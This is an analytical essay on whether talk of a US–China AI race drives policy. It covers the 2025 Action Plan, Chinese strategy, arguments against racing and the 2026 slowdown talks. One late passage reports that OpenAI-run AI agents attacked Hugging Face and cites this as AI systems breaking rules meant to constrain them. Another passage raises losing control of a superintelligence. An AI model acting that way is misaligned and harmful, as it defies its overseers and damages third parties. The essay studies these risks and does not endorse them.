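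Five months after the essay appeared, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Given the timing and the proposal's resemblance to the essay, Aschenbrenner may have influenced the commission, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project wasn't new. Altman had used it in private in 2017, and Samuel Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in *Politico* in 2023. The commissioners had also had two years to think about ChatGPT. In 1939 scientists wrote to their governments soon after a particular fission paper appeared, but no similar letter is known to link the essay to the commission's proposal.

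The proposal had little immediate effect. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that this way of thinking was gaining influence but had not yet changed American military or industrial policy much. Most American policymakers wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

### The Action Plan of 2025

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how Donald Trump, on his first day in office in January 2025, revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Given the timing, R1 was probably a convenient justification for the decision rather than its cause.

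The administration published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race," that July. Its first line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI." The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the Defense Department.

Trump's advisers were mostly not thinking of the race that Tomasik and Aschenbrenner had described. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the administration decided to allow sales of certain Nvidia chips to China again. It later allowed sales of a more powerful chip under certain conditions. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would have little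 reason to let its main rival buy these chips.

Commercial interests are easier to trace. When the administration asked for comments on the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief behind this kind of argument, that a country must give up safety oversight to win, the "Regulation Sacrifice." He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained this way might not last.

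The race argument doesn't always succeed. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws even though its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China.

### Whether race talk fulfils itself

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written four months after China announced its AI plan, separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that some of the talk reflected real changes, such as China's new ambitions and companies' competition for researchers, but they thought people could describe the development of AI in ways that encouraged cooperation.

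In the trust dilemma described earlier, talk of a race could start one. If the talk makes one government doubt that its rival will hold back, that government may start racing. The rival sees this, loses confidence too, and soon starts racing as well. Each can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that the talk was right. To distinguish an accurate forecast from a self-fulfilling one, an observer needs to know what each government was doing before anyone told it there was a race.

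Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that China wasn't racing. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the story of a US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction." He says that almost everyone promoting its stronger forms is in the West, and that many of them benefit from investment or looser rules. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

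Chinese policy gives considerable support to his view. AGI and superintelligence do not appear in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said AGI was not driving Communist Party policy. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, which says it wants to build AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

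Others think both races are real. A Hoover Institution (2026) paper describes two "barely controlled AI races," one between companies and one between the superpowers. The fact that published plans don't mention AGI is also limited evidence, because a government might keep its programme secret. But a very large programme would be hard to hide, and Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

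So far, the prophecy of an AI race has not clearly come true in China. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence," which could be an early sign of change or routine support for research. If China does start racing, American actions may be a stronger cause than American talk of a race. Rhodium Group describes a cycle in which American technology controls provoke Chinese retaliation, and each side becomes more aggressive.

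Some direct evidence suggests that talk of a race does harm in itself. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The remark fits the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worried about, but it comes from one person at second hand, and it concerns a government's promise to win rather than an essay warning against a race.

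### Warnings against racing

People who warn against a race and people who want to win one often agree that superintelligence could be decisive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman use that premise to argue against racing. They wrote the paper just after the commission had made its proposal, so they were answering an existing call to race.

They argue that a country would have to survive three dangers in turn. Its rivals might see the project as a threat to their existence and attack before it was finished. If the country did finish, it might lose control of a system assumed to be powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system might become too powerful for democracy to restrain. Rendall and colleagues add that the unilateralist's curse could apply to building superintelligence as well as to publishing information,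 because the least cautious developer might decide the outcome for everyone.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a country trying to build superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of attack only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, didn't discover the project or thought they could win the race themselves. The first possibility seems to favour secrecy, because an essay that explained the stakes could provoke an attack. But the usual argument for racing assumes that rivals already understand the stakes and will race if America doesn't, so someone who makes that argument can't also rely on the rivals' ignorance.

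Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary uses of AI. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about the long run. They expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, which would make a ban much harder to enforce.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, questions whether going fast makes sense even for someone who cares only about winning. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities are racing, but that doesn't show that any of them should want its horse inside first. Grace thinks people confuse being in a race with having a reason to win it, and so use the fact that others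 are racing to justify endangering everyone or giving up on coordination.

Her argument holds even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is wrong to deny that the Chinese government is racing to AGI, because she accepts that many people are racing and doubts that it is in their interest. But her image doesn't show how dangerous AI is, and a company that expects to profit long before any disaster may have good selfish reasons to hurry.

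A government can start a race on its own but needs a rival's cooperation to avoid one, so an official who reads the arguments for and against racing may find the advice to race easier to follow. This somewhat supports Tomasik's friend. But if careful authors had all kept quiet, Altman, Putin and Aschenbrenner would presumably still have spoken, and officials would have heard the case for racing with fewer replies.

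### The slowdown calls and talks of 2026

Open opposition to a race grew in 2026. In May, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argued that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In June, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* collected essays by critics of the arms-race idea. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports their warning that the idea could become self-fulfilling by narrowing political choices.

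Politicians who favoured cooperation met resistance. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists that spring to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Yet at about the same time, according to Transformer, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, led by Bessent.

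In *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate. Two years earlier he had urged democracies to build AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

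Later that month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The agreement does not commit either government to slow down, but it shows that governments can discuss the dangers of AI while still talking about winning the race.

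Advocates of open analysis can't take credit for these events simply because they came after essays recommending them. In July AI agents run by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident as evidence that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them. The attack may have strengthened the case for caution as much as AlphaGo boosted China's investment in AI. Still, once governments were worried, they could discuss what people had already written about treaties and monitoring.

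### What each explanation predicts

If talk of a race drives policy, we would expect officials to act after influential essays appear, borrow their ideas and sometimes say that an argument changed their minds. If capabilities and self-interest drive policy instead, we would expect officials to act after demonstrations or lobbying and to focus their plans on products, markets and weapons.

| Evidence | Signs that talk mattered | Signs that other causes mattered |
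|---|---|---|
| Timing | The US commission proposed its programme five months after Aschenbrenner's essay | China issued its plan after AlphaGo's victories, and the commission acted two years after ChatGPT |
| Documents | The commission repeated the comparison with the Manhattan Project | China set output targets, and the Action Plan concentrates on infrastructure and adoption |
| Testimony | A Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's first line hurt advocates of guardrails | Chinese advisers credited AlphaGo, and an American official dismissed Altman's claim as a sales pitch |

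The timing of events is easy to check but rarely settles what caused them, because several possible causes came close together. Drafts of the commission's report, or interviews with its staff, could show whether the commission took the proposal from Aschenbrenner. Historians may eventually see such records for the American decisions, but probably not for many of the Chinese ones.

If China later races to build AGI, that alone would not show that talk of a race was the cause. People who think such talk is self-fulfilling expect China to respond to American promises to win. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI as the technology improved. On either view, China would start a large state programme and concentrate computing power in it. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know whether Chinese officials were reacting to American speeches,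 American chip controls or the performance of new models.

The record so far suggests that published analysis influenced what American officials thought the race was about more than when they entered it. China's plan and lobbying by companies gave officials reasons to talk about a race before most of them took AGI seriously. Once they took it seriously, they could draw on theories that researchers had been publishing for years.

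### How much faster

Even if race talk changed policy, it may not have sped up AI development much. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. If fear of China explained the whole increase, it would have added only about $1 billion a year, while American companies were spending hundreds of billions on data centres. Those companies were competing with one another for customers and researchers, and would probably have spent most of that money without a Chinese rival.

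Race talk could have had a larger effect by weakening regulation. The size of that effect depends on how much the rules would have slowed companies. Revoking a requirement to report safety information may save little development time, but it could make an accident more likely by leaving the government less informed. Lobbyists also cited China in opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. That testing might have caused longer delays.

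The chip controls had the opposite effect, at least at first. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories have little reason to concentrate all their resources on ever-larger models. Fear of a race may have slowed one of the supposed competitors, although the controls also gave China a reason to build its own chips.
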